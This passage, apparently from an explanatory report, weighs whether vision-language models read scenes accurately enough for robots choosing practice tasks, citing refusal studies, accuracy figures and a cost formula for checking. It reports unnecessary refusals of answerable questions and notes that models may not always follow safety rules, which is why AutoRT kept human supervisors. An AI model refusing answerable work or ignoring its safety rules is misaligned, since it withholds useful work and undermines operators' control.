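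A model that often declines to answer may be declining the wrong questions. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA correctly refused 96.7% of unanswerable questions, but it also marked almost all the answerable ones as unanswerable. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) measured both missed and unnecessary refusals on spatial questions, including some about hidden objects, and no model had both precision and recall above 55%. A robot that relied on such refusals would skip scenes it could have read and still act on some it had misread.

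### When a reading is good enough

Strong models are arguably already good enough for choosing practice tasks on clear, sparsely filled tables. GPT 5.4 named 95.9% of the objects in the tabletop test by Saccon and colleagues. According to *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), recent models make fewer errors of every type than older ones when describing scenes. Many attempts are also expected to fail during practice, and a grasp at a missing sponge usually wastes only time.

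Rare errors can do more harm than all the common ones together. An error that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would occur about eight times in a run the size of AutoRT's, and if it involves a glass or a blade, it could be dangerous even when average accuracy is high. Wrong object names can also enter the training data unnoticed. If the model misnames the same object every day, the robot gets consistent but false examples.

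The two views mostly apply to different decisions, which an operator can separate by comparing costs. Checking is worthwhile when

q × H > C

Checking a scene reading is worthwhile when the chance of catching an error, multiplied by the time lost by acting on that error, exceeds the time the check takes. If a second photograph takes five seconds and a failed grasp wastes a minute, the photograph is worth taking only if it has more than about an 8% chance of catching an error. If the error could cause damage equivalent to 1,000 minutes of work, the threshold falls to about 0.008%.

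A local test of 299 scenes is far too small to show that an error rate is as low as 0.008%. That would take about 37,000 scenes without an error. For hazards that require an error rate this low, an operator needs protection that works even when the scene reading is wrong. AutoRT used human supervisors and conventional robot safety controls for this, because Ahn and colleagues did not expect the models to always follow their safety rules.
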